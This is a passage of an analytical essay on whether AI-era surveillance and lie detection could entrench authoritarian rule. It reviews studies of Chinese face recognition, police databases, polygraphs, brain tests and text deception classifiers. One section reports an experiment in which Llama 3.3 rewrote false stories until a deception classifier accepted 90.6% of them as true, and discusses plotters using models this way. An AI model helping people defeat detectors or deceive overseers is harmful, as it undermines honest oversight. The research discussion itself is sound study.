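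Surveillance deters people only if they know about it, but early arrests work best when organisers don't know they are being watched. Protesters against an oil pipeline in Uganda, interviewed for *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), all assumed that the state watched them closely. One suspected phone tapping because the government kept learning the protesters' plans and disrupting them, and had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line. Such noises are poor evidence of a tap, so this protester may have feared more surveillance than there was, and the fear had not ended the protests.

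It is hard to measure directly whether surveillance lengthens a ruler's time in office. Autocracies that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but governments capable of it are probably richer and better organised to begin with. The more convincing studies compare places within one country and measure unrest, arrests or obedience.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of unrest in Chinese prefectures, the tier of government below the province, with nearly three million government contracts. They found that public security agencies had awarded 28,023 of these contracts to face recognition firms.

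Police buy more face recognition technology where there is unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of the normal spread) higher, police purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Simply comparing places with and without the technology could therefore mislead someone into concluding that it causes unrest.

To separate cause from correlation, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police cannot choose. Weather matters mostly on days when there is already unrest somewhere in China, since on other days few people are ready to protest. An algorithm therefore combined 18 weather measures with a record of unrest elsewhere, and predicted how much unrest each prefecture's weather would bring in a quarter. The researchers could then check whether equally favourable weather brought less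 unrest where the police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

$$U = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 (W \times A) + \text{controls}$$

Here $U$ is unrest in a prefecture this quarter, $A$ is the face recognition its police had bought by the end of last quarter, and $W$ is the unrest predicted from the weather. If the technology suppresses unrest, $\beta_3$ should be negative. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and nationwide changes. Beraja and colleagues also estimated the equation with other variables in place of $A$. All figures are in standard deviations.

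| What $A$ stands for | Effect of favourable weather when $A$ is average | Change when $A$ is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 |

In the first row, weather that would normally cause about 17 extra incidents in a quarter causes about 13 where the police have one standard deviation more of the technology. The last two rows test other explanations, and neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. If face recognition were only a sign of competent local government, AI bought by hospitals and schools should show the same pattern. If earlier unrest had led to some other crackdown that was what actually reduced incidents, the last row should show it. Cameras without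 face recognition also had no effect.

The main result is not very precise. In two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues ran, it narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so some unmeasured change in policing may have accompanied them.

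In average weather, an extra standard deviation of face recognition lowered unrest by only an estimated 0.008 standard deviations. The technology seems to weaken surges of unrest but have little effect on the everyday level. A ruler afraid of revolution would probably accept that, since everyday unrest rarely brings down a ruler.

Beraja and colleagues find that repression improves the technology. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of nearly half, and many of the new products were for commercial customers. A ruler who buys these systems therefore helps pay for better ones. Beraja and colleagues do not claim, however, that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

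*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer conference paper presented in August 2026, covered far more protests and counted cameras directly. It used computer vision software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with face recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone did not reliably reduce a city's total. There were fewer protests within about 200 metres of them, but some may have moved to the next few streets. These findings are associations, without the earlier study's weather test, but both studies suggest that cameras matter mainly when software can identify faces. That fits early arrest better than deterrence, since a camera looks the same to a passer-by whether or not it has such software.

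### Arrests in place of welfare

A ruler who cannot tell radicals from mildly discontented people can prevent protests by improving public services for everyone. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this works because protests need both groups, and clinics and pensions dissuade the mildly discontented even though they don't win over the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them becomes cheaper than pleasing everybody, so political arrests should rise and public services should get worse.

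Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures appear to have finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 others finished later. Xu compared the change in county spending in the two groups, so that permanent differences between them would cancel out. Public security spending rose 11.6% more in the early group. A different method that accounts for past spending gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

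Public security spending per county rose by about 29 million yuan among the early finishers relative to the later group, while welfare spending fell behind by about 31 million and agricultural spending by 10 million. Welfare spending still grew in absolute terms. Because the shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, Xu doubts that counties had simply run out of money. Xu identified the early finishers from a ministry award for excellent work, which is a weakness because police forces that win awards may differ from others in ways that also affect budgets.

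To study arrests, Xu used the second phase, which installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Human rights groups' lists of political prisoners show about 0.1 more prisoners per county each year in the pilot areas. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Across all 660 counties, that is about 63 extra prisoners a year, although the lists must miss many.

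By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the rest. Xu could not tell whether the police had already arrested most of the dissidents, which would be a lasting success for the ruler, or the dissidents had learned to hide, which would be a failure. Xu concludes only that the surveillance was effective for at least four years.

In the earlier model of Gregory and colleagues, better information reduces the number of innocent victims but makes repression more attractive. Chinese counties were buying off most discontent rather than conducting a terror, and the second effect seems to have been stronger there, since better information brought more political arrests.

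### How far fear goes

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful acts for fear of looking suspicious. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) measured one in an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. A randomly chosen group first read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they do online. The reminder lowered the response rate on politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. A promise that encryption would keep the answers confidential made no detectable difference, perhaps because people did not believe it.

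The random assignment makes this good evidence that reminders of surveillance cause some self-censorship. It is weaker evidence about surveillance itself, because both groups already lived under it and the most frightened people may never have joined the survey. Skipping a question is also a much smaller act than staying away from a protest. The experiment measured the effect minutes after the reminder, and Karpa notes other work suggesting that people return to their old online habits as they stop thinking about surveillance.

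In a longer study, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. New surveillance significantly increased people's everyday compliance with the authorities, but the effect did shrink later, and reinforcing the surveillance did not sustain the initial increase.

Chen and Zhan attribute the decline both to people getting used to surveillance and to their revising their estimate of the risk. If people stop noticing cameras, better cameras will not help a permanent regime much. But if they have learned that minor disobedience usually goes unpunished, a ruler could restore the fear by punishing every offence, which cheap automated review might make possible.

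*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, describes that second possibility, in which cameras would recognise every offender and fines would follow at once. The essay argues that this would stop moral change as well as dissent. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became acceptable partly because people could experiment with them while they were illegal and show others that nothing terrible followed. If the argument is right, perfect enforcement would help lock in a society's values even under a well-meaning government. The essay supports this with historical examples, not measurements, and the fading effect that Chen and Zhan found gives some reason to doubt that the chill would be so complete.

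Publicity about surveillance can also make people feel worse. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a Chinese survey experiment, information about how digital control works greatly reduced positive emotions and slightly increased negative ones. A ruler who advertises surveillance to frighten people will therefore find it harder to keep their goodwill than one who conceals it.

### Informers in East Germany and Poland

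*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) studied the lasting effects of the Stasi's informers in East Germany. The number of informers per head varied between districts partly for administrative reasons, so otherwise similar counties on either side of a district border could have very different numbers. Where there had been more informers, people trusted one another and public institutions less, even after German reunification. A 2016 version of the paper also found less social activity, lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more emigration from the region through the 1990s and 2000s.

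Distrust presumably made it harder to organise against the regime, but East Germany still collapsed, even though it had one Stasi officer or informer for every 57 inhabitants. The economic damage would also weaken a ruler. Xu suggests that digital surveillance is attractive partly because it needs fewer human agents and is easier to disguise, and so avoids some of these problems. There are not yet decades of data to test this.

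Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, used declassified files from communist Poland and found that communities with secret police officers engaged in less sabotage but organised more protests. They used a statistical method meant to rule out the possibility that officers were simply sent to troublesome places. In 2024 they published a correction of three errors in the article. The pattern makes sense if informers can expose a secret plot but cannot stop a crowd, and if open protest lets people who distrust their neighbours show which side they are on.

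### Hidden opinions

People who know the state is watching have a reason to pretend to be loyal. Xu draws on the economist Timur Kuran, who argued that this pretence keeps both the dictator and the dissidents from knowing how many people oppose the regime. A regime can then look secure until shortly before it falls.

Suppose each of ten people will protest once enough others are protesting. One needs nobody else, two need two others each, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only the first person protests, because nobody is willing to be second. Then a price rise angers one of the people who needed two others, and that person now needs only one. That person joins, the two protesters are enough to bring in a third, and so on until all ten are protesting. Before the price rise, a camera would have recorded only one protester, just as it would have if the other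 nine had been loyal.

The best reply is that a ruler can control what people do without knowing what they think. Phone and payment records reveal people's movements and contacts, which are harder to fake than opinions. If the police remove the first protester or frighten the second, the protest never spreads, however many opponents the ruler has. This fits the results of Beraja and colleagues, who found that face recognition mattered most when conditions favoured the spread of unrest from elsewhere. Xu adds that rulers can keep arrests quiet so that fewer people learn to hide. But the ruler must then catch every protest before it spreads, and the hidden opposition remains.

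### Models trained on silence

The political scientist Eddie Yang applies the same objection to AI in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang argues that the more a state represses people, the less useful information their behaviour contains, and the worse the models trained on it become. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang ran 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo through a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity, and found that self-censorship and false displays of loyalty can severely impair such a system. If critics never write openly, the model has few examples of criticism to learn from and recognises it poorly.

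A censoring state can get candid text from abroad. Yang acknowledges in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies help to train AI for repression, but maintains in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more data, more computing power and better algorithms are not enough to solve the problem. Foreign text would teach a model what criticism of a government generally looks like, but probably less about the puns and hints Chinese users invent to get past censors.

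The objection is strongest for systems that judge opinions and weak for face recognition, because pretending to be loyal does not make a person's face harder to recognise. It might be more serious for a singleton than for China, because a world order that censored everybody would have no free societies left to supply honest text, and its archives of older text would slowly go out of date.

### Officials who hide bad news

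Xu points out that Chinese county leaders' promotions depend partly on local stability, which gives them a motive to hide unrest from their superiors. Their subordinates may also skip patrols or invent reports.

Beijing has responded by watching its own staff. Grid workers, who monitor households and mediate disputes, now carry phones that track them, and they must upload live photographs from their patrols. The sociologist Han Zhang and colleagues collected 51,611 procurement contracts covering surveillance of citizens and local staff. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally. Zhang argues that this monitoring has solved the problem of shirking, and that it is cheaper and more acceptable to the public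 than watching everyone.

That seems too strong. A location signal proves that a worker walked down the street, but not that the worker reported an angry conversation there. The people with the most to hide also outrank the grid workers, and some of them run the monitoring. Beraja and colleagues also mention in passing that some scholars think news of local unrest helps Beijing find out what local governments are doing. A system that prevented all protest would deprive Beijing of one of the few sources of information that local officials don't control.

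### Protests under heavy surveillance

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats killed at least ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, the most heavily watched region of China. Many people blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the residents. Crowds protested in Ürümqi and, within days, in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign. In early December the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions. The protests may have affected only the timing, because the virus was already spreading fast and the lockdowns were very costly.

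Surveillance had failed to prevent these protests, perhaps because hardly anyone had organised them. People reacted to the same news at the same time, so there was no plan for the police to intercept. Surveillance worked better afterwards, when police used phone location data to trace people who had been near the protests, questioned them and searched their phones for foreign apps. The demonstrations ended within days, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

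Kazakhstan had an even larger revolt in January 2022, although its government had wide powers over the internet. Karpa describes hundreds of deaths, thousands of arrests, and fighting between protesters and the military. The government survived because soldiers were willing to fight for it.

Protest also continues in less dramatic forms. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened. This is compatible with Beraja and colleagues, since there might have been even more dissent without the technology, and many small disputes may trouble a ruler less than one national movement. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) found that protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia adapt by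 concealing their identities and splitting into smaller groups. These tactics let protest continue, but they may also make it harder to assemble the crowds that bring governments down.

### From Chinese prefectures to a world order

In China, police face recognition probably reduced surges of unrest in the second half of the 2010s, and street cameras probably increased political arrests for several years. But every prefecture in these studies had the same national rulers throughout, so comparing prefectures cannot show whether surveillance kept those rulers in power. It also cannot show the effect of a nationwide shock, such as a lost war or a split in the leadership.

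They also don't cover the regime insiders who, in Svolik's data, removed most of the dictators who fell. Surveillance may still help indirectly. Xu suggests that a ruler who stops protests early needs the army less and so runs a lower risk of a coup, but leaves this for others to test. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. The drop in hiring is some evidence for Xu's idea, though police rarely stage coups.

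There is almost no evidence on whether surveillance keeps rulers in power over generations. If each new system works for about four years before people adapt, a ruler would have to keep producing better ones, and no study has followed a population through many such rounds. The long-lived surveillance states of eastern Europe are a poor guide to a singleton, because they fell after the Soviet Union stopped supporting them and while their citizens could see richer, freer countries next door. A singleton would not depend on a patron, and its citizens would have no neighbouring countries to envy, but no outside power could rescue it if its own soldiers refused to shoot.

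## Lie detection: how accurate it is and what a ruler could do with it

A ruler who relies on soldiers needs to know which of them would refuse an order. Cameras and phone records show whom a general meets, but not what the general has decided to do. The ruler could ask the general, but people are poor at spotting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites an average accuracy of about 54% for human judges, compared with 50% for guessing.

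Nobody has found a sign that appears in every lie and in no true statement. Lie detectors therefore measure something that often accompanies lying, such as tension, recognition or a certain choice of words, and infer the lie from that. (Detecting lies told by AI models is a different technology, because researchers can inspect a model's internal computations.)

### Tension: the polygraph

The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, because lying tends to make people tense. Being accused also makes people tense, so the examiner needs a comparison. *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012) describes the comparison question test, which mixes questions about the offence with unrelated ones whose true answers are already known or presumed. A stronger reaction to the questions about the offence counts as a sign of lying. This works only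 if the unrelated questions would worry an innocent person about as much as the questions about the offence, and choosing them is a matter of judgement. It is hard to think of an unrelated question that would worry a loyal general as much as one about a coup.

Langleben and Moriarty report that the National Research Council's 2003 review put the polygraph's accuracy at around 75%. Results ranged from 55% to 99%, depending on the setting, the questions, the operator and the scoring rules. A 2001 analysis for the US Department of Defense found that the polygraph caught 59% of liars and cleared 92% of truthful people. The average of those two figures is also about 75%, but a test with these rates falsely accuses far fewer people than one that is 75% accurate for both groups.

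People can learn to beat the polygraph. Taha, Baykara and Alakuş (2025), in *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection*, note that anyone who can control their breathing and heart rate can influence the result, and that techniques for doing this have developed while the machine has hardly changed. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, reports that CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two of the agency's polygraph tests while Moscow was paying him to spy.

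American officials still use the polygraph to look for disloyal insiders. In August 2026 examiners tested about 50 of the 1,500 to 2,000 people on the military's Joint Staff to find out who had told journalists about shrinking stocks of munitions, according to *Why has the Trump administration ordered staff to take polygraph tests?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* described tests on some of the highest-ranking officials in the armed forces. Two sources told CBS that nobody in a group of several dozen had failed the questions about leaks.

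That result is odd if the polygraph makes as many mistakes as the research suggests. Suppose the group contained 36 people, all innocent. If the test wrongly fails 8% of innocent people, the chance that all 36 would pass is only about 5%. If it wrongly fails 25%, the chance is about 1 in 31,000. The examiners probably set a lenient threshold, or cleared doubtful cases after further questions. Either would make it easier for a real leaker to pass.

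### Recognition: the concealed information test

The concealed information test is used to detect whether a person remembers something. Suppose a murderer used a knife and the police have kept this secret. The examiner shows the suspect a knife, a gun, a brick, an ice pick and a rope, and measures the reaction to each. The murderer should react most to the knife, while an innocent person has no reason to single it out.

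This design can keep false positives rare. An innocent person who reacts at random has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most to the knife. If the examiner asks about four separate details of the crime, with five options each, that person has a 1 in 625 chance of reacting most to the correct option every time.

The test is difficult to use because the examiner must find four details that only the culprit knows. Langleben and Moriarty say that American examiners dislike it for this reason, although it is the main method in Japan, where courts accept polygraph evidence. To use it against a conspiracy, the police would already need to know something like the plot's code name or meeting place. They could then find out which officers recognised the name, but they could not discover a plot that nobody suspected. The test also would not distinguish a plotter from an officer who had refused to join.

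The examiner can measure recognition through the skin or the brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a rare, meaningful item interrupts a series of unimportant ones, a positive wave called the P300 begins about 300 milliseconds later. Rarer items produce larger waves, as *Item Roles Explored in a Modified P300-Based CTP Concealed Information Test* explains, so the knife appears only occasionally among the other objects. A single response is hard to see in the noise, so the examiner averages many or trains software to classify each one.

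Taha and colleagues reviewed work from 2017 to 2024 and list accuracies of 99.88% with 27 participants, 96.8% with ten, 84.75% with 20, and 83% with a cheap commercial headset. Samples this small make the figures unreliable. The 99.88% study also cut its recordings into overlapping pieces to get more data. If pieces of the same recording end up in both the training and test data, software can score very highly without learning anything about lying.

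Lawrence Farwell, the inventor of "brain fingerprinting", reported 100% accuracy in all his own work with the P300 brain response. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012) replied in *A comment on Farwell (2012)* that his review was misleading and misrepresented the technique's scientific standing. The National Academies say that later independent tests have encouraged some scientists to think the method could become more reliable.

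Taha and colleagues write that an EEG recording would reveal any attempt to trick it. That seems too confident. A suspect might beat the test by giving the brick and the rope a private meaning, which could make them stand out as much as the knife. Researchers take such tricks seriously. *The effect of mental countermeasures* studies them, and the National Academies credit the psychologist Peter Rosenfeld with rigorous tests of both countermeasures and ways to defeat them.

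Another brain wave, the N400, might suit a secret police force better. It responds to things that do not belong together. The National Academies describe how an examiner could show a suspect a series of faces and look for a weaker N400 when a fellow conspirator appears. The police would need only a list of possible conspirators, and no secret details. However, an officer's N400 might also be weaker when he sees an innocent colleague from the same regiment.

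Police in India have used P300 tests since 2003, and Singapore's police bought the technology in 2013. The tests have not spread widely in the United States, probably because suspects rarely volunteer and the police cannot force them to take part. A dictator could force them, and EEG equipment is cheap.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall with activity in each part of the brain. In a typical lie detection experiment, a volunteer takes either a watch or a ring from a room. Inside the scanner, the volunteer denies taking the watch and then denies taking the ring, so one answer is a lie. A computer subtracts the brain activity during true answers from the activity during false ones, and researchers attribute the difference to lying. This assumes that nothing else differed, such as the effort of remembering which answer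 to give.

The National Academies count between 20 and 30 papers on detecting lies with brain scans, from about 15 laboratories. Only a handful tested whether a scan can tell when a particular person is lying, and most of those report accuracy of between 75% and 90%. Nobody has independently replicated any group's findings. One company, No Lie MRI, sold a method that seems to have been based on scans of four right-handed male students.

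In nearly all of these experiments, people lied because a researcher told them to. One study instead let people earn money by lying about whether they had predicted a coin toss. Those lies were more natural, but the researchers had no independent way to tell which individual answers were false. Without that knowledge, called ground truth, nobody can measure a detector's accuracy.

American courts have refused to admit fMRI lie detection at least three times. In *United States v. Semrau*, a health professional accused of defrauding Medicare, the public insurance programme, offered as evidence a scan by a company called Cephos. The company judged him truthful on one set of questions but deceptive on another, then revised the second set, scanned him again and judged him truthful. The judge excluded the evidence in 2010, partly because nobody knew the error rate in realistic conditions, and an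 appeal court agreed in 2012. A New York court and a Maryland court also rejected such scans, and the National Academies found no reported attempt to introduce them in court since 2012.

A ruler who ignored the courts would still face the problem of an unknown error rate. The retest in *Semrau* also shows why the rules for repeating a test matter. If liars have a 25% chance of passing each time, giving only those who fail up to two retests and accepting any pass would let about 58% of liars through.

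### Faces and voices

Cameras could test far more people than scanners could, and without their knowledge. The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project in which animated border guards were to question travellers while software looked for tiny facial movements. The project's designers called these movements "biomarkers of deceit". The Star's *EU's lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021) says the trial ended in 2019.

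The evidence that iBorderCtrl worked was thin. Its predecessor, Silent Talker, had an accuracy of 43% to 54%, according to *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026). The developers of iBorderCtrl then adjusted the system and reported 75.55% accuracy in a test with 32 volunteers. With so few people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) argued in *The politics of deceptive borders* that mass screening of this kind is very unlikely to work because liars are rare.

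Outsiders could not easily check the project's own assessment. The European lawmaker Patrick Breyer asked for the project's documents in November 2018, and argued in his *Briefing* that the public's interest in such research begins when the research begins. AI Regulation's *EU iBorderCtrl* reports that in September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision to give the public only partial access to the documents.

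Newer AI models have not solved the problem either, at least in tests by Miah and colleagues. The tests used 121 clips from real trials, 320 videos of people speaking truthfully or falsely about somebody they liked or disliked, and 1,600 hotel reviews. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and input | Trial clips | Instructed lies | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the task: text | 76.3 | 67.9 | 88.1 |
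| GPT-4o with a few examples: text | 79.6 | 55.7 | 74.5 |
| Conventional neural network: video | 82.1 | 54.1 | – |
| Qwen2VL: text and video | 63.6 | 52.5 | – |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM: voice | 66.9 | 49.1 | – |

The models did much better on the trial clips than on the instructed lies. But the trial clips are labelled by verdict, with a guilty verdict counting as a lie, so a model could do well by learning how people whom juries convict look and sound. In the other videos the researchers knew who was lying, and the video and voice models performed close to chance. The newest models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the test does not show what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

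### Words

A text classifier uses patterns in what people write or say to predict whether they are lying. To build one, researchers collect statements they believe to be true or false and turn each into numbers, for example by counting details or pronouns. They train a computer program to find which patterns go with lies, then test it on new statements. This is the cheapest kind of lie detection, and a government that already reads people's messages could add it without installing anything new.

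The largest review of such systems, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026), covers 289 reports from 25 years and pools the results of 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), compared with 50% for guessing.

| Method | Difference in accuracy (pp) |
|---|---|
| Language model such as BERT, usually trained on the task, compared with simple statistics | +3.5 |
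| Large language model, mostly just prompted, compared with simple statistics | −1.2 |
| Researchers told people to lie but could not verify each statement, compared with verified statements | +5.7 |
| Researchers inferred the lies, for example from court verdicts, compared with verified statements | −5.2 |
| Test on a different set of data, compared with a test on the same set | −4.7 |

Large language models therefore brought no improvement, and the quality of the data mattered more than the sophistication of the software. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that the researchers could verify. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but could not check what those people wrote. About 26% relied on inference, including human guesses about who was lying.

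The loss on new data averages 4.7 points but can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which a model that could detect false opinions failed completely on false intentions. A ruler wants to know about intentions, but more than two-fifths of the reports were about fake reviews. About 82% of the reports used only English.

Ordinary lies may also be harder to detect than those in most experiments, which ask people to invent a whole story. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked about 1,000 people to describe a real event and then rewrite the account with some lies that would benefit them, such as inflating their experience in a job interview. The typical false version was two-thirds true. A language model that the researchers had trained to tell the two versions apart was right only 64% of the time. A disloyal colonel would probably lie this way,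 describing his week truthfully but leaving out one meeting.

### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues infer that verbal lie detection has an accuracy ceiling of 70% to 75%, mainly because very different methods achieve similar results. Trained people who score statements by hand against a checklist reach about 70%, and interviews that make lying mentally harder reach about 71%. Software reaches 74.4%, and 25 years of progress in computing have made little difference. All these methods analyse words, so their accuracy may be limited because liars and truthful people talk too much alike.

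However, 74.4% is an average across many good and bad models, so it doesn't show how accurate the best one could be. RoBERTa got 88% of the hotel reviews right, but this is weaker evidence against a ceiling on accuracy than it looks, because the genuine reviews came from travel websites and the fake ones from paid volunteers. Software could therefore learn to tell the two sources apart rather than detect lies. About a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used this data or closely related data.

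Wrong labels could also create a false ceiling. Let $a$ be a detector's true accuracy and $e$ the share of statements that researchers have labelled wrongly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the accuracy that the researchers measure is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A perfect detector would score only 75% if a quarter of the labels were wrong. If a tenth were wrong, a measured 74.4% would mean a true accuracy of about 80%. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the limit on accuracy. But they cannot explain all of it, because models did 5.7 points worse on statements researchers had verified than on unverified ones.

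The finding about large language models is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on 12 reports, and in most of them researchers gave a general-purpose model instructions without training it on lies. Loconte and colleagues also stopped searching the databases in March 2025. In the experiments by Miah and colleagues, specially trained large language models did best on text. Loconte and colleagues say only that current research conventions are unlikely to raise the limit on accuracy, and they recommend training one large model on every available collection of lies.

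A ruler could check statements against surveillance records, which few researchers can do. Phone data can show that an official who claims to have stayed at home was across town. The ceiling does not apply to this check, because the computer compares the claim with a fact instead of judging the official's words. Lies verified this way would also make excellent training data, but they would all be about events. The police would have few verified examples of lies about loyalty other than confessions, and frightened people confess to things they have not done.

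### Rewriting a lie until it passes

Liars can also practise against a detector that works from words. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained a classifier on about 4,500 personal stories, and it classified 78% of new ones correctly. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, then reworded stories that it had classified correctly with high confidence, trying to reverse the classification without changing the meaning. They had up to ten attempts at each story and saw the classifier's score after each one.

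| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Average attempts to reach the best version of a lie | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| True stories that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |

On an accuracy index running from 0.5 to 1, the classifier fell from 0.86 to 0.59 when people tried to fool it and to 0.77 when Llama did. It held up better against Llama only because Llama was so bad at making true stories look false. A plotter only needs to make false stories look true, which Llama did very well. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama makes general changes that signal truth, while people use the signs of lying more deliberately.

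A real suspect would find it harder to fool the detector, because the police would not reveal the score after each attempt. But somebody might steal a copy of it or practise on a similar one. The method works best for written declarations, because nobody can consult a chatbot during an interrogation, although a suspect could rehearse a polished answer beforehand. Llama 3.3 is an old model that anyone can download, so the experiment probably understates what a plotter could do today.

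### A loyalty check on 200 officials

Suppose a ruler uses the 75% detector from the earlier example of an inner circle to test 200 senior officials, ten of them disloyal. On average it catches 7.5 of the disloyal officials and wrongly flags 47.5 of the 190 loyal ones, so again only about 14% of those flagged are disloyal. The chance of catching all ten is under 6%. Declaring every official loyal would be correct for 95% of them, so a high accuracy figure for this kind of test means little by itself.

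A ruler would still do well to choose bodyguards from the 145 officials who pass, because on average only 2.5 of them are disloyal, or 1.7%, compared with 5% of all the officials tested. A test's usefulness also depends on which errors it makes. With the polygraph accuracy reported in the 2001 analysis (59% of liars caught and 92% of truthful people cleared), the test would catch about six of the disloyal officials and wrongly flag only 15 loyal ones, so about 28% of those flagged would be disloyal.

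Repeating the test could help a great deal if each test's errors are independent of the others. The table shows the average results for the 75% detector under that assumption.

| Rule for flagging an official | Disloyal caught | Loyal flagged | Disloyal share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 7.5 | 47.5 | 14% |
| Fails two tests out of two | 5.6 | 11.9 | 32% |
| Fails three out of three | 4.2 | 3.0 | 59% |
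| Fails at least two out of three | 8.4 | 29.7 | 22% |
| Fails at least six out of eleven | 9.7 | 6.5 | 60% |

In practice, however, tests tend to be wrong about the same people. If anxious loyal officials always failed and calm traitors always passed, eleven tests would give the same result as one.

Different methods tend to make different mistakes. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, had 20 people carry out a mock crime and tested them a week later. Skin responses depended more on how deeply people had processed a detail than the P300 brain response did. They also cite evidence that the two measures together detect memories better than either alone. A ruler could combine them, but the police would still need to know a secret detail to ask about.

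The ruler might also ask a trusted officer to review the machine's results. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement tended to make an accurate detector less accurate. Both the reviewer and the examiner who runs the machine can also protect friends and condemn rivals. The most dangerous insiders may never take the test. In 2026, the Pentagon's examiners did not test some senior officials, including General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

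### Confessions

A poor detector can still produce confessions, because a suspect can only go by what he believes about it. Suppose confessing brings a penalty $C$, and being caught in a lie brings a larger penalty $L$. A guilty suspect who cares only about the expected penalty will confess if

$$d \, L > C$$

where $d$ is the chance of detection that the suspect believes in. The machine's real accuracy does not appear in the formula. If confessing means three years in prison and being caught lying means ten, a suspect who puts the chance of detection above 30% does better to confess, even if the machine is an empty box.

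Innocent people make a similar calculation. If they trust the machine, they expect to pass and have no reason to confess. But someone who fears a 40% chance of failing by mistake expects four years on average for telling the truth and three for a false confession. With harsher penalties for failing, a smaller risk is enough to make innocent people confess. If $L$ were 20 years, a 25% risk would be enough. Each false confession would look like proof that the machine worked.

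Belief can also affect the measurements themselves. In one version of the concealed information test, people receive feedback on how well they are hiding what they know. *Belief or disbelief in feedback influences the detection efficiency* found that the test's success depended on whether people believed the feedback.

Drawing on a 27-year career with the CIA, O'Neill (2026) calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. Even inaccurate tests may be useful for some purposes. The Pentagon's investigators reportedly wanted to deter future leaks as well as find past leakers. McHardy (2026) reports in *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* that in November 2026 the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with lie detector tests. Making a threat requires almost no resources, but neither case provides evidence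 that leaks became rarer.

This kind of power probably fades as people learn how often the machine fails. It could help a ruler through a short crisis, when plotters have little time to find out. A permanent regime could keep the machine's failures out of the newspapers, but examiners and plotters who had passed the test would still know about them.

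## Filter bubbles: what ranked feeds do to political views

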